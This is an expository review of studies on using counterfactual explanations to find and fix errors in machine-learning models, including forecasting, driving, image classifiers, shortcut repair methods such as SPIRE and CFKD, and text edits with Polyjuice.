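Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, showed people explanations of a model's errors. They worked with Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer whose analysts were reluctant to trust complex forecasting models. The model predicted each store's monthly sales from 45 features. It was accurate overall, but about 4% of its forecasts had large errors, defined as those that exceeded the third quartile of all errors by more than 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles.

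Their method, MC-BRP, explains a large error with ranges of feature values, somewhat like the interval counterfactuals in the house-price experiment. It picks the features that mattered most to the forecast, tries thousands of ordinary values for each, and keeps those that would have brought the forecast close enough to the actual sales. From these it calculates each feature's "reasonable range" (the mean plus or minus one standard deviation) and a trend showing whether the forecast rises or falls with the feature.

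In one example, a store had 9,628 contract hours, above the reasonable range of 4,140 to 6,565. Its advertising costs, transactions, staff numbers and floor area were also above their ranges. Since the forecast rises with each of these five features, the forecast for this store must have been too high.

An MC-BRP explanation tells an analyst whether the forecast was too high or too low and which inputs pushed it there, but not necessarily what caused the error. For example, if roadworks kept customers away from a large store for a month and the model has no data on roadworks, it will forecast normal sales. MC-BRP will find that the forecast for a smaller store with fewer staff would have been closer to the actual sales, so the explanation will list the store's size.

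The researchers' own check suggests that unusual values predict errors poorly. The five most important features all lay outside their ranges for 48% of the large errors, but also for 24% of the acceptable forecasts. Large errors are rare, so about 92% of the forecasts with this pattern would have been acceptable.

### What the retailer's staff understood

The study's 75 participants included data scientists, human resources staff and senior managers from the retailer, and researchers from the University of Amsterdam. Forty-four participants saw the explanations and 31 did not.

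Those who saw explanations answered three test questions. Two gave them a store's values and the explanation, and asked whether the forecast would have a large error. On each, 84.1% answered correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The third told them that the error was large and asked how to change the inputs to get a reasonable forecast, and 75% got it right. The average was 81.1%. (The paper's conclusion gives 84.5% and 76.2% instead, figures that would fit 42 people better than 44, so they may come from an earlier draft.)

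These scores show that most people could read the explanation. To answer the first two questions, they only had to compare each value with the range beside it. The scores don't show that the explanation improved anything, because the control group never answered the same questions. Lucic and colleagues had tried the questions on people who saw no explanation, but those people found them confusing, so the researchers instead asked the control group whether it had enough information to tell why a forecast had gone wrong. It might have been better to show the control group the typical range of each feature across all stores, so that it had some information to use in answering the original questions.

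When both groups rated their attitudes, people who saw the explanations agreed more strongly that they understood why the model made large errors. They were not significantly more likely to trust the model, support its use or consider its outputs mostly reasonable. This is better than a rise in trust, since an explanation of a model's failures is no reason to trust it more. But without an objective comparison, we can't tell whether these people actually understood the errors better.

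None of the participants tried to fix the model, and Lucic and colleagues state that they did not use the explanations to improve it.

### What should the car have done?

Some errors come from a series of decisions. A self-driving car may crash because it changed lanes four seconds earlier, and a description of the moment of impact won't include the lane change. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) generates counterfactuals for such failures by changing the actions that led to them.

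The program controlling the car had learned to drive on a simulated motorway by trial and error. At each step it could change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. When the car crashed, ACTER searched for alternative sequences for the last five actions that would have avoided the crash. It gave priority to sequences that changed few actions, changed recent ones, and would still have worked if the other cars had behaved differently. It found at least one alternative for 89% of 247 crashes. In simulations with varied traffic, its sequences avoided the crash about 85% of the time, compared with 76% for the best of five simpler methods.

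The researchers then recruited 60 people through an online platform. Half saw ten crashes with ACTER's explanations. The other half saw the same kind of crashes with explanations that identified which action to change but not what to do instead. Everyone then saw nine new crashes without explanations.

| | Counterfactual sequences | Only the action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the action that led to the crash | 42.6% | 42.2% |
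| Found an alternative that would have avoided it | 17.0% | 18.5% |

Each group gave 270 answers, and the groups in the top row differ by only one correct answer, 115 against 114. In the bottom row, the group that had seen the alternatives was slightly less successful at finding new ones. A study of this size could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points, but the results show no sign of the large advantage the researchers had hoped for.

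People who saw the counterfactuals reported more confidence in their understanding (p = 0.034) and rated the explanations more useful, detailed and actionable. Gajcin and Dusparic worry that this confidence was false, which fits the drink-driving experiments. But the evidence for greater confidence in this study is weak, because the researchers made eight such comparisons with one-tailed tests, and none of the results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

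The null result is more about learning than about debugging. A developer investigating a crash would see the counterfactual for that crash, which shows a way it could have been avoided. The participants instead had to work out the answer for new crashes from ten earlier examples. They also weren't experts, and Gajcin and Dusparic hope to find out whether people who know such systems would do better. Even with a correct answer, a developer would still need to know why the program chose the wrong action and how to retrain it.

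### How people correct a misread digit

In these studies, software chose the counterfactual and people interpreted it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* asked people to make their own. The researchers trained a network to read handwritten digits. It was 98.9% accurate, and they picked 50 of its 107 mistakes. They then asked 42 computer science students to edit each image with a digital pen and eraser so that the network would read it correctly. They also generated counterfactuals for the same images with four algorithms, including the one that Wachter and colleagues introduced.

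The students made much larger changes than three of the four algorithms. Their edits turned an ambiguous scrawl into a clear 5, whereas the algorithms tended to alter a few pixels and leave the digit looking ambiguous. The network gave the correct digit an average probability of 0.94 for the students' versions, compared with 0.66 for the best algorithm's. Half of the students were told to make the smallest change possible. They changed less than the others, but still more than the algorithms did.

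A pilot with five people and 30 quick sketches gave similar results. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades. The algorithms changed scattered pixels, or in one case failed to produce a counterfactual.

The researchers conclude that people make changes with a typical member of the correct class in mind. This is probably right, but the study's design exaggerates the difference between people's edits and the algorithms'. An algorithm can query the network after each tiny change and stop as soon as the label switches. The students couldn't see when the label switched, so they had good reason to overshoot. The researchers also averaged all the edits of an image before comparing them with the algorithms' versions, and an average of many drawings tends to look more typical than any one of them.

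More importantly, nobody in the study used a counterfactual to find a fault. The edit people would make themselves may not help them debug. If a student redraws a smudged 5 as a perfect 5, almost any network will read it correctly, so the edit reveals little about the network being debugged. A change of three pixels reveals something specific about that network but may mean nothing to a person. Debugging needs a change that people can recognise and that depends on what the network has learned, which concept-based methods try to provide.

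*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) examines whether the usual distance measures match what people want. In its main study, 41 people were given realistic credit applications over two days. It concludes that the difficulty of each change should be measured separately for each user. This is sensible for recourse but matters less to a developer, who doesn't have to carry out the change.

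*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* describes an experiment in which Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people draw common objects for a program to recognise. When the program failed to recognise a drawing, some people saw other drawings of the same object, and others saw similar drawings of different objects. For example, someone who had drawn an avocado might see more avocados, or a pear and a potato. Seeing drawings of the same object improved people's understanding of the program and their ratings of its ability, but seeing drawings of different objects did not. Cai and colleagues thought the drawings of different objects might have been too surprising.

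### Practitioners who can change the model

The most direct recent test of people debugging image models is also one of the smallest. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers investigate errors made by CLIP. Their tool breaks the model's representation of an image into components with readable labels, such as "woman" or "text". It lists how much each contributed to the prediction and lets users turn any of them up or down. If a component has activation a, the user picks a setting m between −1 and 1, and the tool replaces a with

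a′ = a × (1 + m)

so that −1 switches the component off and 1 doubles it. Strictly speaking, this changes the model's internal state and not its input, so it isn't a counterfactual explanation, but it answers the same kind of question.

In one task, text written over a picture had misled the model. In the other, swapping a man for a woman moved the model's prediction towards a lower-status job, such as from doctor to nurse. Participants first studied the contributions alone, and then got the controls. Seven of the eight participants identified the problem with the text, and all eight identified the gender bias. With the controls, all eight corrected both kinds of error.

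Some participants corrected an error without identifying the problem or the component responsible. A developer who stopped there would get the right output for one image but leave the fault in the model, just as raising the applicant's income in the loan example would have reversed the refusal but left the false record in place. The participants themselves warned that a correction might not work for other images or might have side effects.

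Labarta and colleagues report that all eight participants moved from inspecting the model to testing hypotheses about it, and that six based their trust on how it responded to changes. This is encouraging because a test can prove a plausible explanation wrong. But all the participants used the controls second, after becoming familiar with the task, and there was no separate control group, so the researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the change in reasoning to the controls alone.

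*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) uses a stronger design, though not to test counterfactuals. It describes a tool that diagnoses faults in the code of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In its user study, 21 people who had worked with such networks worked on faults from real software projects. In two scenarios they had the usual evidence, such as logs and outputs, but not the tool's diagnosis. The researchers then compared each proposed repair with the one that had fixed the original problem. A similar study of counterfactuals would give developers a misclassified image, with or without a counterfactual, and count how many repaired the network.

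## Finding and removing shortcuts in image classifiers

A shortcut causes errors across many images, but developers can easily miss it because their test images usually contain the same misleading pattern as their training images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, put a watermark on every picture in a set of celebrity photographs and made it bolder on most of the smiling faces. A network trained on these pictures learned to use the watermark to tell who was smiling. Software then altered photographs of unsmiling people until the network's answer changed. In one altered picture the person smiles, while in another the mouth is the same and the watermark is bolder, which could alert even a developer who had never thought about watermarks to the shortcut.

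The concept-based methods in the previous section can only identify concepts in their library. Editing an image doesn't require a library, but someone has to notice what changed and work out whether the classifier caused the change.

### How software edits a photograph

To avoid invisible adversarial perturbations, the software edits images with a generative model, which has learned from many photographs to produce realistic ones. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced DiME in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), and they believe it was the first method to use a diffusion model for this purpose.

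A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. DiME first adds random noise ε to a photograph x:

z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

As the number of steps t rises, α_t shrinks and less of the photograph remains. DiME adds 60 steps of noise out of a possible 200, which hides the fine detail but keeps the overall layout. The diffusion model then removes the noise one step at a time, filling in plausible detail as it goes. DiME steers each step with a loss that has two main parts:

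L = λ_c · L_class + λ_p · L_perc

L_class falls as the classifier's probability for the desired answer rises, and L_perc rises as the picture moves away from the original. At each step, DiME changes the picture in the direction that reduces L. If the classifier's answer hasn't changed by the end, it starts again with a larger λ_c, much as Wachter and colleagues raise λ until their search reaches its target.

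The classifier learned from clean photographs, so its response to noisy ones is unreliable. DiME therefore completes the denoising at every step, calculates the loss on the clean result and uses that loss to correct the noisy picture. One explanation takes about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model. In a small test, DiME changed the classifier's answer for 97.9% of pictures, compared with 19.7% when the researchers applied the classifier to the noisy pictures directly.

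The edit can expose a shortcut because the loss favors changing the classifier's output but penalizes changing the image. If making a watermark slightly bolder raises the probability of "smiling" as much as a broad smile would, the search will tend to alter the watermark because that changes the image less.

### Changes that come from the generator

The classifier guides the edit towards a different answer, but the diffusion model fills in the details. If smiling people in the diffusion model's training photographs wear more make-up, it may add make-up along with a smile, even when the classifier responds only to the mouth. A developer looking at the result can't tell which change affected the classifier's answer.

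Tests by Jeanneret and colleagues show that the generator itself affects the results. When they added noise to pictures and removed it without guidance from the classifier, the classifier's answer still changed for 8.6% of them. DiME also altered the shapes of hands and pendants, which are unrelated to smiling. Most changes of answer did require guidance, which shows that something in the edit affected the classifier, but not that every visible change did.

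Earlier researchers tested whether edits reveal shortcuts by training classifiers on extreme data, such as photographs in which all the men smile and none of the women do. A method passed if its edits changed both the smile and the person's gender. Jeanneret and colleagues object that real data contain many weaker correlations. They also object to rating edits as better when they change fewer attributes, because an edit that exposes a shortcut has to change more attributes than one that doesn't.

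Their alternative is the correlation difference. It uses CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. Let q be the attribute that the edit is meant to change, such as smiling, and a any other attribute. The correlation between their labels in the data is c_qa. A separate network judges which attributes are present before and after each edit, and c′_qa is the correlation between the changes in q and the changes in a. Then

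correlation difference = Σ_a |c_qa − c′_qa|

A low value means that attributes change together in the edits about as much as they occur together in the data. DiME scored 2.30 and the earlier method DiVE scored 2.36, a difference of less than 0.002 for each of the other 39 attributes. DiME had looked clearly better on the count of changed attributes, with 3.72 against 4.63 for smiles, but Jeanneret and colleagues concluded that this count was misleading about DiME's superiority.

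But the correlation difference can't separate the classifier's influence from the generator's, because it compares the edits with the data rather than with what the classifier relies on. Suppose smiling and make-up have a correlation of 0.3 in the data, and a classifier responds only to the mouth. Edits that change only the mouth describe this classifier correctly, but they add 0.3 to the score. If the generator also adds make-up often enough to match the data, make-up contributes nothing to the score, even though the edits wrongly suggest that the classifier uses it. The network that evaluates the edits was also trained on CelebA, so it may have learned the same correlations.

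### Peeky and Stretchy

A more direct test needs a classifier whose reliance on each feature is known. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, created one using pictures of two invented animals made of blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs pulled in, while a Stretchy has the same pair pushed out. In some pictures the legs are in between, so the animal could be either. Stretchies in those pictures are more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helps a classifier tell them apart. Stretchies also tend to have rounder blocks, but this adds no information when the legs are ambiguous. The background colour and the animal's posture are unrelated to its class.

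Because software draws the animals, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and count how often the classifier's answer flipped. They also avoided using a separate generator. Their classifier is an invertible neural network, which converts a picture x into a list of features z = φ(x) and can convert the features back into the same picture. Its output is w · z + b, so the software makes a counterfactual by adding a multiple of w to the features and converting the result back:

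x′ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

This changes the output by α(w · w). The edit therefore comes from the classifier's own features, with no second network that could add other patterns.

The researchers recruited 240 people online, all with academic degrees, and analysed the answers of the 192 who had understood the task. Each person saw one kind of explanation and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. In the counterfactual group, 62 people saw rows of pictures in which one animal gradually changed into the other. Another 59 saw pictures with highlighted regions representing concepts that software had found inside the network. The remaining 71 saw a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's output, from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". This group corresponds to the AI-only control in the decision experiments, because the grid shows only inputs and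 outputs.

| Attribute | Changing it flipped the answer | Correct judgement | Right with counterfactuals | Right with the grid | Right with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | Relevant | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal's colour | 7.1% | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background colour | 2.6% | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
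| Posture | about 3.6% | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

People who saw counterfactuals judged an average of 4.2 out of five attributes correctly, compared with 4.0 for people who saw the grid, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.441). The concept group did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Many participants expected the software to highlight only a relevant feature every time, but it often highlighted the whole animal.

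Counterfactuals and the grid had similar totals, but the results differed by attribute. The counterfactual group did better on leg position (P < 0.001) and colour (P = 0.033) and worse on the background (P = 0.033). The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, but they corrected for making several. The advantage on colour makes sense. Some people reasoned that colour couldn't matter if there were blue animals of both kinds, and most of them missed the colour bias. A row of counterfactuals showed a single animal changing colour as the classifier's answer changed.

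The edits caused the errors about the background. Sixt and colleagues trained another network to measure each attribute and found that the background changed by an average of 0.045 along a row, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Of the people who saw counterfactuals, 21 said they noticed the background changing, and 12 of those 21 concluded that it was relevant, which accounts for nearly all of the group's 13 wrong answers on this question.

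These people were not entirely wrong, since changing the background occasionally flipped the classifier's answer. But background changes didn't push the output in a consistent direction, whereas changes in the animal's colour did. When an edited picture changes several things at once, it doesn't show how much each one contributed, even if the generator was built from the classifier itself.

Finding a shortcut also doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. In pilot studies, participants considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

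### Faults that nobody has listed

Sixt and colleagues told participants which five attributes to consider, but a developer usually has no such list. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people find shortcuts they have no reason to suspect. The study covered feature attribution, concept activation (which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept someone has named) and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction, but it did not cover counterfactuals.

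The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut in training images: a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. In a control condition, participants saw only the model's predictions.

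None of the explanations helped participants detect the shortcuts if they had not been warned. Among those who had been warned, the researchers found evidence that only concept activation helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. A warning about watermarks, or a concept library that includes them, may therefore help people find a watermark problem more than the explanation does.

Shortcuts are hard to find partly because a developer may have only images without them. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations of such images didn't reliably distinguish faulty models from sound ones. When images did contain the shortcut, feature attributions sometimes wrongly suggested that a sound model relied on it.

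Counterfactuals could in principle do better with ordinary images, because an edit can add a tag that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed their planted faults similarly. They took images that a model had not assigned to the class associated with the shortcut, added the shortcut, and called the model faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of them to that class. Because they knew what to add, their results don't show whether a generator would find the tag by itself, or whether a developer who hadn't been warned would notice it. A blurred background would be harder still, since generators can blur pictures for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

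A developer may see a change in a medical image without knowing whether it is medically important. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, DeGrave and colleagues (2023) therefore asked dermatologists to examine edited images from five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from similar-looking lesions. The edits pointed to features that dermatologists use themselves, such as pigment patterns in the lesion, but also to colour balance and the texture of the surrounding skin, which should not affect the diagnosis. Developers can test a suspicion about colour balance without a generator by shifting the colours of ordinary photographs and running the classifier again.

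### How practitioners look for bugs

Practitioners often identify suspected shortcuts by hand. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, interviewed machine-learning practitioners about how they investigate image classifiers. The practitioners checked which classes had the most errors, looked through the data, formed a hypothesis from one picture and tested it on others. In one of the researchers' examples, a model seems to recognise a gila woodpecker by the cactus it is standing on, so the practitioner checks whether the model does the same in other pictures. A few practitioners wanted to know what a model would predict if something like the cactus weren't there.

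The researchers then built an experimental tool that combined many kinds of explanation. It could answer such what-if questions only approximately, using text descriptions of the images, because editing the images themselves was too complex to set up. Two-thirds of the 18 practitioners who used the tool identified bugs. All 18 had the explanations, so the study can't show how many would have found the bugs without them. Some explanations also led people to the wrong bug by seeming to confirm what they already believed.

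Counterfactuals protect against this mistake only if people also try edits that could prove them wrong. Someone who suspects that a model identifies woodpeckers by the cactuses in the photos can test this by removing the cactus, and also by removing the bird and leaving the cactus. If the model still classifies the image as a woodpecker without the bird, that is strong evidence for the suspicion.

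### Taking the people out of tennis pictures

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes SPIRE, which runs the first kind of test for every pair of objects in a collection of photographs and then uses edited images to repair the model. One such collection is COCO, in which people have outlined the objects. SPIRE takes pictures that contain both objects, removes one and counts how often the model's prediction about the other changes. When it removed the people from pictures of tennis rackets, the model's prediction about the racket changed 63% of the time. SPIRE ranks the pairs by this figure, and a person decides which of the strong patterns are shortcuts.

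Reducing a pattern to one number saves developers from interpreting explanations image by image. In one tennis picture, the model missed the racket after the researchers removed the player, and it still reported a racket after they removed the racket. A feature attribution map for that picture could have led somebody to think, wrongly, that the model was ignoring the player.

SPIRE has a version of the generator problem, since the grey box it can use to hide a person might itself change the model's answer. Plumb and colleagues also looked at unedited photographs, where the model detected 86.6% of the rackets in pictures with people and 41.2% in pictures without. This comparison is imperfect too, because rackets may look different when nobody is holding them. But the two tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that the model uses people to detect rackets.

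To repair the model, SPIRE adds edited pictures to the training data until rackets are about as common in pictures without people as in pictures with people. Careless editing can create a new shortcut. If a developer added only pictures of rackets in which grey boxes hid the people, every grey box would appear with a racket, and the model could learn to detect rackets from the boxes.

Consider 200 pictures, half of them with a racket and half with a person, in which 90% of the pictures with a person also have a racket:

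| Picture contains | Original | After SPIRE | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

SPIRE makes each of four kinds of edit with probability (2p − 1) / (2p), where p is the share of pictures with a person that also have a racket. With p = 0.9, this is 0.44, or 40 pictures out of 90. SPIRE removes the person from 40 copies of pictures that contain both, and the racket from another 40. It also adds a racket to 40 copies of pictures with neither, and a person to another 40. The group with only a person and the group with only a racket each grow from 10 pictures to 90. Knowing that a picture contains a person then no longer helps to predict whether it contains a racket. Knowing that SPIRE edited the picture doesn't help either, because half of the edited pictures have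 a racket.

The last column describes an earlier method that removes one object at random from each picture. Afterwards, 62% of pictures with a person still contain a racket, compared with 33% of pictures without one, so the shortcut still helps.

Plumb and colleagues report that SPIRE repaired models more effectively than earlier methods, and that the repaired models were also more accurate on two other collections of photographs without retraining. SPIRE also found shortcuts in which the presence of one object, such as a cat, makes the model less likely to report another, such as a tie. In its standard form, however, it needs an outline of every object. It suits shortcuts that a developer can cut out of a photograph or paste into one, and it's less clear how it would handle a shortcut such as colour balance.

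### Labelling the edits

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) doesn't need outlines, because a generative model makes the edits. Delzer and Bender explain how it would repair the network that uses watermarks to detect smiles:

1. Software edits each training photograph until the network's answer changes.
2. A "teacher", either a person or another model, says whether the person in the edited photograph is smiling.
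3. If the teacher thinks the true answer has changed too, the edit is valid and the software discards it. If the teacher thinks the person is still not smiling, the software adds the photograph to the training data with the label "not smiling".
4. The network trains on the enlarged data.

The photographs from the third step are the most useful for correcting the network because they show unsmiling people with bold watermarks, a combination that was rare in the original data. The share of edits the teacher accepts as valid also roughly measures progress, since it should rise as the network stops using the watermark.

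The teacher's task is easier than the one Sixt and colleagues set, because the teacher judges what is in the picture and doesn't have to work out what the network relies on. This makes the generator's influence less of a problem. If the generator also changes the background unnecessarily, the edit would mislead somebody trying to explain the network, but the teacher's label can still be correct and the picture can still be a useful training example.

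### Nine tests of repair

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other methods. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups of images on which the network does worst. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of the network on a small balanced set. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC look for the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes this direction from the representation, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it. All four require information about which training images contain the shortcut.

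The researchers deliberately made the problem difficult. In most of their tests, the network had only 800 training images, with just eight of each of the rarest kinds, in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the symmetric version of a data set, the shortcut was present in 2% of one class and 98% of the other. In the asymmetric version, it was present in half of one class and 2% of the other.

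Each task has four groups of images, one for each combination of class and shortcut. The researchers averaged the accuracy across the four groups so that a network couldn't score well by classifying only the common groups correctly. The last column of the table gives CFKD's effect on whichever group the network classified worst.

| Task and shortcut | Unrepaired | CFKD | Best other method | Worst group, before and after CFKD |
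|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% (RR-ClArC) | 1.8% to 88.3% |
| The same, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% (RR-ClArC) | 12.0% to 78.0% |
| Smiling; watermark, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% (RR-ClArC) | 7.3% to 51.2% |
| The same, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% (RR-ClArC) | 1.0% to 84.4% |
| Blond hair; gender, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% (RR-ClArC) | 38.2% to 52.1% |
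| The same, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% (RR-ClArC) | 40.6% to 67.9% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% (RR-ClArC) | 9.2% to 45.9% |
| The same, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 81.8% (DFR) | 42.1% to 36.2% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5% | 83.9% | 82.7% (DFR) | 48.1% to 66.7% |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine tests. Across all nine, it raised the mean from 64.7% to 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC, 75.2% for P-ClArC, 71.3% for Group DRO and 68.8% for DFR. But it had the highest worst-group accuracy on only four tests. On the symmetric tissue images, RR-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy to 68.7%, compared with 45.9% for CFKD.

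The other methods also had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers gave them correct labels for the shortcut, which in practice somebody has to produce. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with SpRAy, which groups images by the similarity of their feature attribution maps, but couldn't get usable labels for four of the nine data sets. Even where they could, only 20% of the images that SpRAy placed in one rare group belonged there. Sometimes it grouped images by something the researchers hadn't planned, such as a black bar that appeared only in one class. The bar could also be a shortcut, and somebody looking only for the colour cast would have missed it.

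CFKD had a different advantage, because its teacher was a model that Delzer and Bender had trained on a balanced version of the data, in which the shortcut didn't work. Through the teacher's labels, CFKD could benefit from examples that the other methods never received. To keep the comparison fair, Delzer and Bender had even withheld the separate balanced data that DFR normally uses. The teacher stood in for a human expert, who would also bring outside knowledge but might make more mistakes and would need far more time. With four edits for each of 1,000 training and validation images, the expert would have to label about 4,000 pictures.

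The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from using counterfactuals. A useful control would be to give the same teacher an equal number of randomly altered images, then train the network on the teacher's labels. This isn't an independent test of CFKD either, since Bender helped develop the method and both researchers have written about it before. They trained one network per data set, all of the same type, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

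The failure on the asymmetric tissue images is harder to explain. CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered accuracy on the worst group, while three of the other methods raised the average to between 81% and 82%. The edited images looked plausible to Delzer and Bender. Some changed the structure of the cells and others changed mainly the colour, as expected if the network used both. But the researchers weren't pathologists, and they couldn't tell whether the edits were realistic or whether the teacher had labelled them correctly. They tried several other settings without finding the cause.

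## Testing language models with altered text

A developer who replaces one word in a sentence knows exactly what differs between the two inputs, whereas editing a photograph can change it in unintended ways. A person can also ask a language model, unlike an image classifier, which change would have altered its answer. Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for both practices. Changing the text and running the model again tests how the model behaves, while asking the model tests whether it describes its own behaviour correctly.

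Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, give a short example of the first. They examined a model that flags toxic comments, trained to correct an earlier model's fault of treating mentions of religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity. They added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the new model had flagged correctly. The model then classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic, so the correction seems to have reversed the bias instead of removing it.

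Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. His doctor asks what would need to be different for the model to predict a low risk, and the model answers that his blood pressure would need to be 110. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to explain the term "self-generated counterfactual explanation". The model's answer may be false, so to check it, somebody has to give the model the same patient with a blood pressure of 110 in a new conversation.

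### When a changed answer is a fault

Sometimes a model should change its answer when the text is altered. When Wong and colleagues changed "a marvel like none you've seen" to "a failure like none you've seen", the predicted sentiment correctly went from positive to negative. An edit exposes a fault if the model's answer changes when the right answer doesn't, or stays the same when the right answer changes. Someone therefore has to judge the altered text, much as the teacher in counterfactual knowledge distillation judges altered photographs.

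The three toxic comments printed in the paper scored 0.51 or 0.52 before the change, just above the model's 0.5 cutoff for toxicity. Adding a neutral word such as "Tuesday" to the same comments would show how much of the effect comes from naming a religion. The 74.4% figure also applies to a version of the model with a simplified final layer, which the researchers built to make it easier to inspect. The original model's answer changed for 62.2% of the same comments.

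### How Polyjuice writes its edits

People tend to try the edits they already have in mind. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) give the example of someone who changes "It is great for kids" to "It is not great for kids" but never thinks of "It is great for no one". Their program, Polyjuice, writes a varied set of edits automatically. They made it by further training GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences.

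A user gives Polyjuice a sentence and can choose from eight types of change, including negating the sentence, changing a quantity, and inserting or deleting a phrase. The user can also put a blank where the change should go. For example, Polyjuice can change the quantity in "A dog is embraced by the woman" to produce "Three dogs are embraced by the woman". If the user gives no instructions, Polyjuice picks the type and place itself. A filter then discards edits that GPT-2 scores as much less probable than the original. Crowd workers judged 76% to 86% of the edits, depending on the data set, likely to have been written by a native speaker.

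*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that Polyjuice writes its edits without using the model under test, and only afterwards uses that model to select the edits that change its prediction most. This makes Polyjuice a poor way to find the closest counterfactual. It matters less for debugging, because the full set of edits also includes some that should have changed the model's prediction but didn't.

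### One odd case and 895 others

Wu and colleagues used Polyjuice to analyse the errors of a natural language inference model. Such a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Researchers already knew that these models tend to predict "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains a negation.

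In one pair, the premise was that a woman is holding a baby by a window, and the hypothesis was that she is looking out the window. The model correctly predicted "neutral". When Polyjuice negated the hypothesis, the model still predicted "neutral" for "is not looking" but switched to "contradiction" for "isn't looking", although the two phrases mean the same thing.

The researchers then negated the hypotheses of 895 pairs that the model had correctly called neutral. "Not" and "n't" each switched the answer to "contradiction" roughly 43% of the time, but replacing a word such as "a" or "the" with "no" switched it 92.8% of the time. A developer who had stopped at the first pair would have tried to fix a difference between "not" and "n't" that barely exists, and would have missed the much larger problem with "no". Some of the switches may have been correct, since negating a hypothesis can make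 it contradict the premise, but Wu and colleagues report that many were not.

### How much human effort it saves

Wu and colleagues report that Polyjuice reduces the effort of producing labelled examples by about 70%. In an earlier project, people took about two minutes to write each altered inference example. Labelling one generated by Polyjuice took about 36 seconds, including time lost on work that failed quality checks. The saving is approximate because the figures come from different projects with different workers, but it is plausible that judging a sentence takes less time than writing one.

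The researchers tested the best publicly available model for each of three tasks on the labelled edits whose correct answer differed from the original's. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.9% on sentiment, from 91.6% to 72.3% on inference and from 87.5% to 75.3% on recognising duplicate questions.

Adding the edits to a model's training data also helped somewhat. A sentiment model trained with 2,000 of them was 89.7% accurate on film reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the sentiment, compared with 86.5% for a model trained with 2,000 additional ordinary examples. The two models were about equally accurate on ordinary reviews. Giving the second model the same number of additional examples separates the benefit of the edits from that of having more data.

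### What thirteen graduate students couldn't predict

In the study closest to debugging, Wu and colleagues recruited 13 graduate students who had experience with model explanations. The students examined a model that predicts whether two questions are duplicates. For each example, they saw the model's prediction and a feature attribution for every word, then wrote an average of six edits of their own and saw the model's outputs. Finally, they predicted its outputs for six new edits.

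Two of the six were Polyjuice edits that software had selected because they contradicted the attributions. Either editing a low-scoring word changed the answer, or editing a high-scoring word didn't. The students got 45% of these wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of their own edits had changed the highest-scoring words, so they had learned little about the rest of the sentence.

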